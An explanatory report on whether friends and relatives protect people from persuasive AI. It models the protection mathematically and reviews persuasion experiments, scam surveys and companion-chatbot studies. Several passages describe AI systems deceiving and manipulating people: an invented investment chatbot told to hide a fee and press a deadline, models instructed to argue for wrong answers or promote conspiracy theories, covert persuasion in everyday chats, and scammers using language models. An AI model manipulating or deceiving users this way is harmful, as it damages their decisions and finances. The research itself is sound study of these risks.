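# Do trusted human companions protect people from persuasive AI systems?

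## What a human companion could do against a persuasive AI

People often discuss a doubtful decision with someone they trust before acting on it. AI systems can now argue, reassure and press a point in conversation, and a friend or relative outside that conversation might help protect the person from being persuaded. It is hard to say how much protection they give, because several things have to go right before a friend's judgement can change the outcome.

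Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on an investment website where to put her savings. The site's owner earns a high fee on one of its funds and has told the chatbot to steer customers towards it without mentioning the fee. For half an hour, the chatbot answers her questions, plays down the fund's poor record and reminds her that the offer closes on Friday. The woman has a sister who knows something about money. She could call her sister that evening, or she could first mention the fund at Sunday lunch, after she has invested. She might never mention it, since the chatbot has been helpful and there seems to be nothing to discuss.

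In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors, and found that criminals there already widely use language models, the software behind chatbots. In these scams, an operator builds a friendship or romance over weeks of text messages, then leads the target to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Operators also move promising targets to encrypted private apps early on, which starts to isolate them.

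### Persuasion, manipulation and the people involved

In the invented case, the woman is the target, that is, the person whom an AI system, a scammer or a group is trying to persuade. The chatbot is the persuader, and the sister is a human companion, meaning someone the target trusts and can consult.

A companion chatbot, as distinct from a human companion, is software that people use for friendship, comfort or romance. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes exchanges with such software as feeling mutual but remaining lopsided, and cites findings that people with smaller social networks are more likely to seek company from chatbots. If so, the people with the fewest friends or relatives to consult may also spend the most time with software that could persuade them.

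*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides definitions that later experiments have borrowed. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion is rational when it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. If the chatbot had shown the woman the fee and the fund's true record, and she had still chosen the fund, that would have been rational persuasion, even if the fund then lost money.

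Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise while also shaming the client. Experts also disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure commonly count as manipulation too, even though they are easy to notice. The entry sorts most theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

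The difference between pressure and trickery affects how a companion can help. If the woman complains that the chatbot keeps bringing up Friday, her sister can spot the pressure from that complaint alone. But the woman cannot mention the missing fee, because she does not know about it, so her sister has to check the fund's documents herself to find it.

A companion may also do some good without detecting any manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation works and the result is bad for the person. For example, a sister who notices nothing odd about a chatbot, but knows that a fund the chatbot recommends is a poor one, can still prevent the outcome harm.

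### Three steps that all have to work

For the sister to save the money by recognising the manipulation, the target must first consult her in time, before the money leaves. Call the probability of this c. The sister must then recognise the manipulation from what she hears or can look up; r is the probability that she does, given that the target has consulted her. Finally the target must heed the warning, and h is the probability of that once the sister has given one. Let q be the probability that the persuader succeeds when the target is alone. If a heeded warning always ends the matter, and a failure at any step leaves the target exactly as exposed as before, the persuader succeeds with probability

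q(1 − c × r × h)

With the invented values q = 0.65, c = 0.4, r = 0.6 and h = 0.5, 650 out of 1,000 targets would give in if they were alone. With companions available, 400 consult one in time, 240 of these reach someone who sees through the manipulation, and 120 heed the warning. Of those 120, 42 would have resisted anyway, so the warnings protect 78 people. The number who give in falls from 650 to 572, a drop of about 8 percentage points. This gain is small even though the companions spot the manipulation 60% of the time and their warnings are heeded half the time.

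The gain is small because the three probabilities multiply. A companion who always recognized manipulation (r = 1) would lower the persuader's success rate only to 0.52, since six in ten targets would still not ask her in time. If every target asked in time but companions were no better at recognizing manipulation, the rate would fall to about 0.46. To cut the persuader's success in half, each of the three steps would have to work about 79% of the time.

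A case from Singapore shows that a companion can recognize a scam and still fail to convince the victim. AsiaOne's *Elderly man loses $70k to fake 'AI Robot' investment scheme* (2026) describes a 68-year-old man, given the pseudonym James, who befriended a woman on TikTok. At her urging, he put about $40,000 into a bogus "AI Robot" platform during November 2025. He turned to his son only when the platform had blocked his funds and he needed a loan to release them. The son inspected the website, searched government directories for the product and concluded that it was a scam, and they went to the police. James did not believe it and carried on without telling his family. He had lost around $70,000 by the time he accepted the truth in mid-December.

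In this case, the target consulted the son late. He correctly recognized the scam, but the target did not heed his warning and kept paying in secret, so he had no second chance to argue. The persuader was an online "friend" who also spoke on the phone, and nothing in the story suggests a chatbot. One anecdote can't establish how often consultation, recognition or heeding fails, but it does show that a target may keep paying even after a close relative gives a correct warning backed by a police report.

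### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies the same rates to every target, but the people who give in most easily may be the least likely to consult anyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the targets give in 90% of the time when alone and consult someone 10% of the time, while the other half give in 40% of the time when alone and consult someone 70% of the time. The averages are still q = 0.65 and c = 0.4, but the persuader now succeeds in about 59% of cases instead of 57%, because the people who consult most often were already less likely to give in.

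A companion may also agree with the persuader. The sister might look at the fund, like it and say so, removing the woman's last doubt. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a 2025 paper, reports an experiment on an artificial version of this situation. Some participants chatted with a persuading AI agent alone, while others chatted with the persuader and a second AI agent that either came to agree with it or kept disagreeing. In the worked example, if three in ten of the companions whom targets consult endorse the fund, and an endorsement raises the persuader's chance of success to 0.85, the overall chance of success goes back up from 0.57 to about 0.60.

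A larger gap in the formula is that it ignores warnings against honest advice. A sister who calls everything a scam has a perfect r, so the formula makes her look ideal, but she would also talk the woman out of a sound pension fund. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with wardens, which are second AI models that read a user's conversation and privately warn the user of manipulation. The harm depends on how often the AI system is right. If nine in ten of its recommendations are sound, a companion who talks the target out of half of all recommendations at random will stop five bad decisions and forty-five good ones in every hundred.

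*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. Neither term implies manipulation, since an honest system can be mistaken. A companion who makes the target distrust everything the AI says reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Any fair test of companions therefore has to include cases in which the AI gives good advice, and measure how the companion affects whether the target accepts it.

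### Why a survey proves less than an experiment

Asking people who have encountered a scam whether they talked to anyone and whether they lost money can't by itself show whether consulting someone helps. Those who talked could have lost money less often even if talking had no effect.

A survey can make consulting a friend look protective even if it has no effect. Suppose it covers 500 cautious people, 10% of whom lose money, and 500 trusting people, 50% of whom do, whether or not they consult a friend. If 400 of the cautious people consult one but only 100 of the trusting people do, 18% of those who consult a friend lose money, compared with 42% of those who don't. This gap of 24 percentage points is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who ends up in each group and not from the safeguard. Selection can also make consulting look useless or even harmful, when people like James speak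 up only once they are in trouble.

Surveys of scam targets also depend on who comes forward. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that tracks scams. There were more than 1,400 respondents, according to *These Behaviors Make You a Scam Target*, an article from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States. Such a survey may miss people who didn't bother to report a scam because a relative had dismissed the offer, as well as people who were too ashamed to tell either a relative or the Bureau.

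Surveys also depend on memory. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), a later survey on which beliefs go with falling for scams, warns that it relied on people's own accounts after the event, and that the experience of fraud might have changed the beliefs it measured. Memories of advice could change too. After a heavy loss, someone may remember a brother's vague unease as a clear warning. Surveys are still the better guide to how often people consult anyone when their own savings are at stake, but they don't reliably show whether consulting someone made the difference.

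A randomised experiment deals with selection by assigning people to treatments at random. The finance task that Akbulut and colleagues ran resembles the invented case. Participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either read cards that favoured one fund or chatted with an AI model instructed to push one, and divided the money again. About a third were randomly assigned to the cards, a third to a model told to use manipulative tactics, and a third to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive. Each group should contain similar proportions of cautious and trusting people, so a clear difference in the results points to the treatment.

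Experiments also have weaknesses. Researchers cannot ethically expose participants to ruinous losses, so the stakes are small, and a single chat poorly represents weeks of courtship by text message. Participants also face the persuader alone. In a related task on public policy, Akbulut and colleagues barred people from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the invented charities. These designs estimate q. To measure what a companion adds, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to call a friend before deciding.

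No experiment appears to have involved both a persuasive AI system and a real friend, so the case for human companions rests on four related bodies of evidence. Experiments on AI persuasion and AI advice, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) and *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), measure how far people follow an AI system, either alone or when they also see a second opinion from another source before deciding. Research on conformity and group discussion, which goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, examines what people do when everyone around them agrees and what changes when someone openly disagrees. Research on scam prevention, such as the 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues, compares people who lost money with people whom a scammer approached without success. Studies of people who left cults look at what relatives and friends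 did while the person was still inside, often after the group had spent months or years turning its members against outsiders.

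## How strongly AI systems persuade people who face them alone

How much persuasion there is for a companion to prevent depends on q, the persuader's success rate when the target is alone. Estimates of q vary widely between experiments. AI systems that argued with people directly changed their views substantially, while one that slipped its argument into everyday chats barely changed them.

### AI systems against champion debaters

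In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell the targets which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

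The expert groups had good reason to try hard, since the best performers in each won up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues. The table shows the average shift each human group produced, beyond any shift in the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | No preparation | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | The best of 1,154 online workers after four rounds | 7.2 |
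| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions, four of them world champions; 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI systems produced a shift of about 13 points. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among targets who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

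The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Targets received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. It is easy to give away part of a £1 bonus received minutes earlier, so this is weak evidence about what people would do with their savings.

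AI advice does not always change what people do, even when they like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and more convincing than the human adviser, yet donations did not differ across the three groups. This chatbot was meant to advise, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to raise money.

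The researchers attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can deliver. Debaters took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, those that made more claims persuaded more. But the number of claims may not be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and still did as well as the restricted AI.

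Targets were poor judges of accuracy. Those whose persuader made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied. This makes it harder for a companion to help. Few of the statements sounded wrong to the target, so the target can't tell the companion which ones to check, and checking all 37 claims would take hours.

Other experiments also show that AI conversation can persuade people more than older methods do, though the size of the effect depends on the subject and the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Opinions of presidential candidates seem to move less than opinions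 of a single policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss one subject with a persuader, but ordinary users choose what to talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

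Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect may have been weak because friends, relatives and colleagues counteracted the chatbot's influence. Over eight weeks, a participant could easily have heard opposing views from them. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the researchers varied the chatbot but not whom participants talked to. Asking participants about their conversations wouldn't settle the question either, because people who discuss an issue with others may already differ from those who don't.

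The covert argument in the eight-week study may have persuaded people less than the open conversation for simpler reasons. Someone who wants help with a recipe or an email gives a chatbot few openings to discuss economic policy, and any effect of one exchange may fade before the next. Secrecy itself probably did not weaken the effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran AI conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Beliefs fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 in the group without the notice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could have detected only a large difference, but its results do not suggest that openness makes an AI many times more persuasive. The open conversation in the eight-week study had the person's sustained attention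 to the subject, which the covert argument mostly lacked.

Researchers testing the influence of friends would do better to start with the open conversation. If friends halved its 21-point effect, researchers could detect the change with a much smaller sample than they would need if friends halved the covert effect of 1 point.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a related distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and most persuasion experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion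 outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now buy the technology.

This is reassuring about politics, where most people can avoid the conversation, but less so about the woman with the investment chatbot. She started the conversation and stayed on the subject for half an hour, so her situation is more like the open conversation than the covert one, even though the chatbot hid its aim.

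### An adviser that keeps being wrong

A person who uses the same chatbot repeatedly might learn to distrust it without anyone's help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

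Over the first four conversations, one group of students had an adviser that always argued for the right answer, another had one that was right half the time, and a third had one that was always wrong. After each conversation, the students answered again and then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the student's view.

The students did learn from the always-wrong adviser's errors. When it disagreed with them, they took its side 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. Over the same period, the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95%. But the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. Even after students had seen the always-wrong adviser fail four times in a row, it persuaded 61% of them on this question, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers expected to switch by chance.

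Jones and colleagues report that people who never saw the correct answers did not learn which adviser to trust. They sided with a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and with a consistently right one 38% of the time. For people who did get feedback, the summary figures are 21% and 67%. The 21% is well below the 61% in the first experiment, probably because two of the later experiments ended on a question that participants felt sure about.

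People rarely learn right away whether an everyday decision was correct, and it can take years to find out that a pension fund is bad. A companion who looks up the fund's record could give them that feedback early, which may be one of the more useful things a companion can do. The experiments do not test this directly, because their feedback was immediate and always correct, whereas a companion's opinion may come late or be wrong.

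Even with feedback, the students had trouble working out why the adviser was wrong. Those whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers, who were other participants, 65% of the time, so a companion can't assume that being human is an advantage.

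### Labels, warnings and the passage of time

Labeling AI messages may not make people more resistant to them, though it would be easier than relying on friends. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

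Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar pattern in politics, where people listened more openly to the opposing side when they thought an AI had written the message. Labeling a message as AI-written may therefore make people less defensive, at least on topics where they would otherwise resist a human opponent.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Mor Naaman of Cornell University warned people about the bias before and after they used a biased AI, and "nothing helped", according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a better result for a short general warning. In its basic design, a random half of participants saw the warning before a conversation with a persuasive model. A friend's warning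 differs from both because a friend can refer to the particular offer and answer the person's objections.

Much of the effect of an AI conversation wears off even without a safeguard. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their targets again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Conversations with other people may have contributed to the decline, but their influence could not be separated from ordinary forgetting in the follow-up.

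The effects can last over shorter periods. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen those views had no visible effect.

When persuasion fades, it helps people less if they have already acted on it. A voter whose opinion shifts in March may have returned to their earlier view by a November election, but an investor who sends money to a scammer does not get it back when the doubts return.

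### What a blanket safeguard would cost

The abilities that make AI systems dangerous can also correct false beliefs. In two experiments from 2024, conversations with an AI produced unusually large drops in belief in conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues have since repeated the result in new experiments. Their participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and an AI then argued against their reasons. In the second new experiment, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100. It fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

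Most of the persuasive effect came from facts. In the first of the new experiments, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, while an AI instructed to persuade without evidence lowered it by only 3.8. A single tailored message kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect, which suggests that much of the persuasion can happen before a friend has a chance to interrupt. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, on a study ADL supported in 2025, also reports lasting reductions from fact-based conversations.

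In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. By that measure, a friend who talked 100 believers out of listening to such a chatbot would leave about 22 of them with a false belief they would otherwise have come to doubt.

Friends may reinforce some people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues asked participants whether people close to them agreed with the theory. Even in the quarter who reported the most agreement, the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than the control conversation did. The researchers found no clear sign that the AI's effect was weaker for people whose friends agreed with the theory, or for those who had already heard many arguments against it. But the friends took no part in the conversation, and might have defended the theory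 if the participant had called them.

An AI can mislead people as effectively as it can correct them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them, so a person's good impression of a chatbot is no evidence that it is telling the truth.

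The same experiments point to two better safeguards than refusing to listen. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs it had created. A companion who can supply the correction may be able to undo some of the damage, provided the target has not yet acted on the belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might match an AI's success at debunking if they could supply comparable evidence. Few friends know that much about the Moon landings, but a sister with the fund's documents in front of her might have the evidence she needs.

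### Targets with nobody to ask

In nearly all of these experiments, the target faced the AI alone. Hackenburg and colleagues paired each target with one persuader in a chat window. Jones and colleagues told their students not to use outside sources for the initial questions, and excluded one who admitted to using some during the experiment. Participants in the eight-week study, however, could talk to anyone they liked.

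The human persuaders were also strangers to their targets. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the target already knows and trusts, and note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. An AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater might still be less persuasive than the target's sister, if the target tells her about the conversation.

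## Whether people under persuasion consult anyone

A trusted companion can help only if they hear about the persuasion before the person acts on it. No study seems to have recorded how often people consult someone while an AI system is trying to persuade them, so the best evidence comes from scams. Researchers have asked scam targets whom they talked to, and former scammers have described how they kept targets from talking to anyone.

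### What scam targets told researchers

The 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues covered 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. About 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money. More than four in ten of those who engaged therefore lost money.

Among the people who engaged, those who chose not to discuss the offer with anyone at the time, or had nobody to discuss it with, were more likely to lose money. Single, divorced and widowed respondents were more likely to have nobody. People who lost money were also lonelier, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 3 to 9, compared with 4.0 for people who lost nothing. The scale was based on how often they felt left out, isolated or short of companionship. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so the typical victim in this survey was only mildly lonely.

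The survey report doesn't give the share of people who talked to someone or how much difference it made, so it can't provide a value for c, the probability that a target consults a companion in time. Other kinds of checking were uncommon even among people who engaged with the scammer and escaped. Only 26% had researched the offer, and 16% had looked into the scammer's background.

*Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the survey by type of scam, accounting for income, loneliness and other differences between respondents. In scams that promise a gain, such as prizes, fake jobs and investments, people who chose not to discuss the offer were more likely to lose money. In scams that rely on threats, such as a bogus tax bill, and in sales of goods that do not exist, people who had nobody to talk to were at greater risk.

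The woman's fund most resembles the scams that promise a gain. If the pattern holds for her, having a sister matters less than deciding to call her. But only 23 of the 1,408 reports concerned investments, so this result mostly reflects other offers. The respondents were also a small and unusual group. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people who had reported scams, and fewer than 2% completed the survey. Almost three quarters of the respondents had a college degree.

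### Whether talking made the difference

Doubt may lead people both to call a friend and to stop, which could explain much of the link between talking to someone and keeping one's money. Of the people who engaged but lost nothing, 71% said they had felt that something was not right.

Doubt is a weaker explanation for the losses of people who had nobody to talk to, since they did not choose to be without someone. But they may differ from other people in ways that are hard to measure, such as a recent bereavement or a strong wish for the offer to be real. A large loss could also make someone lonely, and the survey measured loneliness only after the loss.

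Another flaw in the survey makes discussing an offer look less useful than it may be. The researchers asked only people who had engaged with the scammer whether they had discussed the offer with anyone. If a husband persuaded his wife not to answer a letter, she counted as not having engaged, so the survey missed his help.

A later study with a different sample, *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, found no sign that companions protect people. American postal inspectors investigating mail scams intercept the envelopes in which victims send their payments. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote to the return addresses and analysed replies from 823 people aged 60 or over. They compared how many times respondents had paid a scammer in the past year, adjusting for age, income, education, marital status and other differences.

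| Characteristic | Difference in number of scam payments | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, per point on a scale from 1 to 3 | 46% more | 28% to 67% more |
| Living with others | 2% more | 18% fewer to 26% more |
| Contact with friends and family, per point on a scale from 1 to 4 | 6% fewer | 15% fewer to 3% more |
| Asking trusted people about financial decisions, per point on a scale from 1 to 4 | 10% more | 2% fewer to 23% more |

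Only the result for loneliness is clearly different from zero. The researchers had predicted that people who asked for financial advice more often would pay scammers less often. But when they left out respondents who had skipped questions, people who asked for advice more often had paid scammers significantly more often.

These results do not show that asking for advice is useless. The sample came from households that had already paid a scammer, so it left out people whose friends had stopped them from paying. The question about advice covered financial decisions in general, and a person may discuss a mortgage with a daughter but never mention a lottery letter. Some people may have started asking for advice only after a loss. DeLiema and colleagues suggest two further explanations: scammers often tell victims to keep an offer secret, and victims sometimes hear about a fraudulent scheme from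 someone they trust. *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same survey, adds that the quality of a relationship may matter more than how often people talk.

A much larger survey also suggests that living with another adult does little by itself to protect people from fraud. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* reports answers from 26,225 adults of all ages. After adjustment for age, education, finances and other differences, people who lived with another adult had only 6% lower odds of monetary fraud than those who were the only adult at home. The two groups did not clearly differ in identity theft or buying scams.

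Gimm and Beach (2020), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, classed 12.5% of 528 Americans aged 60 or over as socially isolated. So most older people who tell no one about an offer probably have someone they could tell.

Doubt can lead someone to ask for advice, but the advice may not protect them. DeLiema and colleagues interviewed a swimming coach who had received a cheque for far more than his usual fee, with a request to forward part of it to a travel agent. He was suspicious and asked his girlfriend and other friends, who convinced him that he had nothing to lose. He kept his money only because an employee of the payment company stopped the transfer.

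### A trial that could separate talking from doubt

Researchers could separate the effect of talking from the effect of doubt by randomly encouraging some people to talk. They could use a fake scam, like the one Gary Mottola of the FINRA Foundation describes in FINRA's *The Latest Research* (2024), a recorded panel discussion. Researchers posing as an invented government agency contacted older adults by email, phone and post, told them that someone might have obtained their personal information, and asked them to confirm some details. About 16% engaged without any scepticism.

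Suppose researchers give 2,000 people the same leaflet about scams. A random half also name a friend and agree to call that friend before answering any request for money or personal details. Some weeks later, everyone receives the fake scam. In the group with only the leaflet, 200 people consult someone before responding and 160 hand over their details. In the group with the agreement, 500 consult someone and 100 hand over their details. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works. The agreement led to 300 more consultations and 60 fewer failures, so the extra consultations prevented one failure for every five:

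(160 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 0.2

The researchers must compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, because comparing only those who called a friend with those who did not would bring back the selection effect. The calculation also assumes that the agreement helps only by leading people to consult someone. If naming a friend makes people warier in general, the true benefit of talking is smaller than 0.2.

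Researchers could run the same trial with a persuasive chatbot in place of the fake agency to measure how many people call a friend on their own. A simpler experiment, in which every participant had to call a friend, would show only how well friends recognise manipulation and whether people listen to them.

### How persuaders keep targets from asking

Some scammers forbid their targets to talk to anyone else about the call. DeLiema and colleagues interviewed two men who, at 18, had worked in a call centre near Mumbai, posing as American tax officials. When targets asked whether they could consult a friend, the men told them that targets "cannot discuss these things with a third party", or the case would appear in public records.

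The callers also kept people on the phone all the way to a shop, where they made them buy gift cards to pay the supposed tax bill. This took up time when the targets might have talked to someone else. Romance-baiting scams last for weeks, so operators cannot stay on the line, but moving the conversation to a private messaging app serves a similar purpose.

The callers coached targets on how to act around people they could not avoid, telling them to keep smiling and to say that the cards were a present for the family. DeLiema and colleagues interviewed a 19-year-old student who fell for a scam of this kind. When a cashier sensed that something was wrong and asked whether everything was all right, the student, still on the phone to the scammer, replied that she was just chatting with a friend. Such coaching can defeat even a companion who asks the right question, because the target gives a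 false answer.

These interviews are good evidence that scammers use such tactics, but they don't show how many targets would otherwise have called someone. The evidence on urgency is broader. In the 2019 survey, people who lost money reported significantly more time pressure than those who engaged but lost nothing.

A deadline can prevent consultation even when the person has nothing to hide. Suppose a woman talks to her sister every Sunday and would happily mention a fund that a chatbot recommended. If the chatbot first recommends it on a random day of the week and gives her two days to decide, the chance that the Sunday call comes in time is two in seven. With a week to decide, she would always talk to her sister first. A short deadline also keeps people with some doubts from consulting anyone, unless their doubts are strong enough to make them call sooner than usual.

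Shame can keep people from consulting anyone, even if the persuader does nothing to encourage it. Among DeLiema and colleagues' respondents, 43% of those who had not engaged with the scammer considered scam victims gullible, as did 36% of those who had lost money. A target who expects a friend to think less of them may therefore be right. In a panel discussion that FINRA recorded, Marti DeLiema described interviews with about 27 people who had lost money in gift card scams. Many felt deeply ashamed and struggled to make eye contact.

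That shame came after the loss, when a companion could no longer prevent it. There is less evidence that shame keeps people quiet beforehand. After interviewing 17 scam targets, DeLiema and colleagues offered a hypothesis for further research: some people avoid checking with others because they think asking questions makes them look unintelligent.

All this evidence concerns human persuaders. The owner of the investment website could instruct its chatbot to set deadlines or discourage outside advice, and a deadline before the Sunday call would have the same effect as one set by a person. Such instructions may also be less necessary with a chatbot. The tax scam frightened people, which often makes them want to talk to someone, but the investment chatbot gave the woman no reason to be afraid.

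### Taking the question to a chatbot instead

Many people now ask chatbots for advice they might once have sought from a friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. So at least 61% had asked AI for advice and also had a close friend they could have asked.

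People can consult both a chatbot and another person, so survey results about chatbots replacing people are more worrying. According to CHC, a children's mental health organisation in California, about one in three teenagers who use companion chatbots have chosen to discuss something important or serious with the chatbot instead of a person. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which most of the young people with an AI companion found the companion easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

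A person can have close relationships and still confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old American woman who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents and best friend did not know how much she was suffering, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Her friend found the conversations on her laptop months later. The case is an example of non-disclosure rather than persuasion. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to others, but one case cannot show whether she would have told someone without it.

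In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell which came first. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) cites a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use them more. If both are true, people with the fewest companions may gradually have even less contact with those companions.

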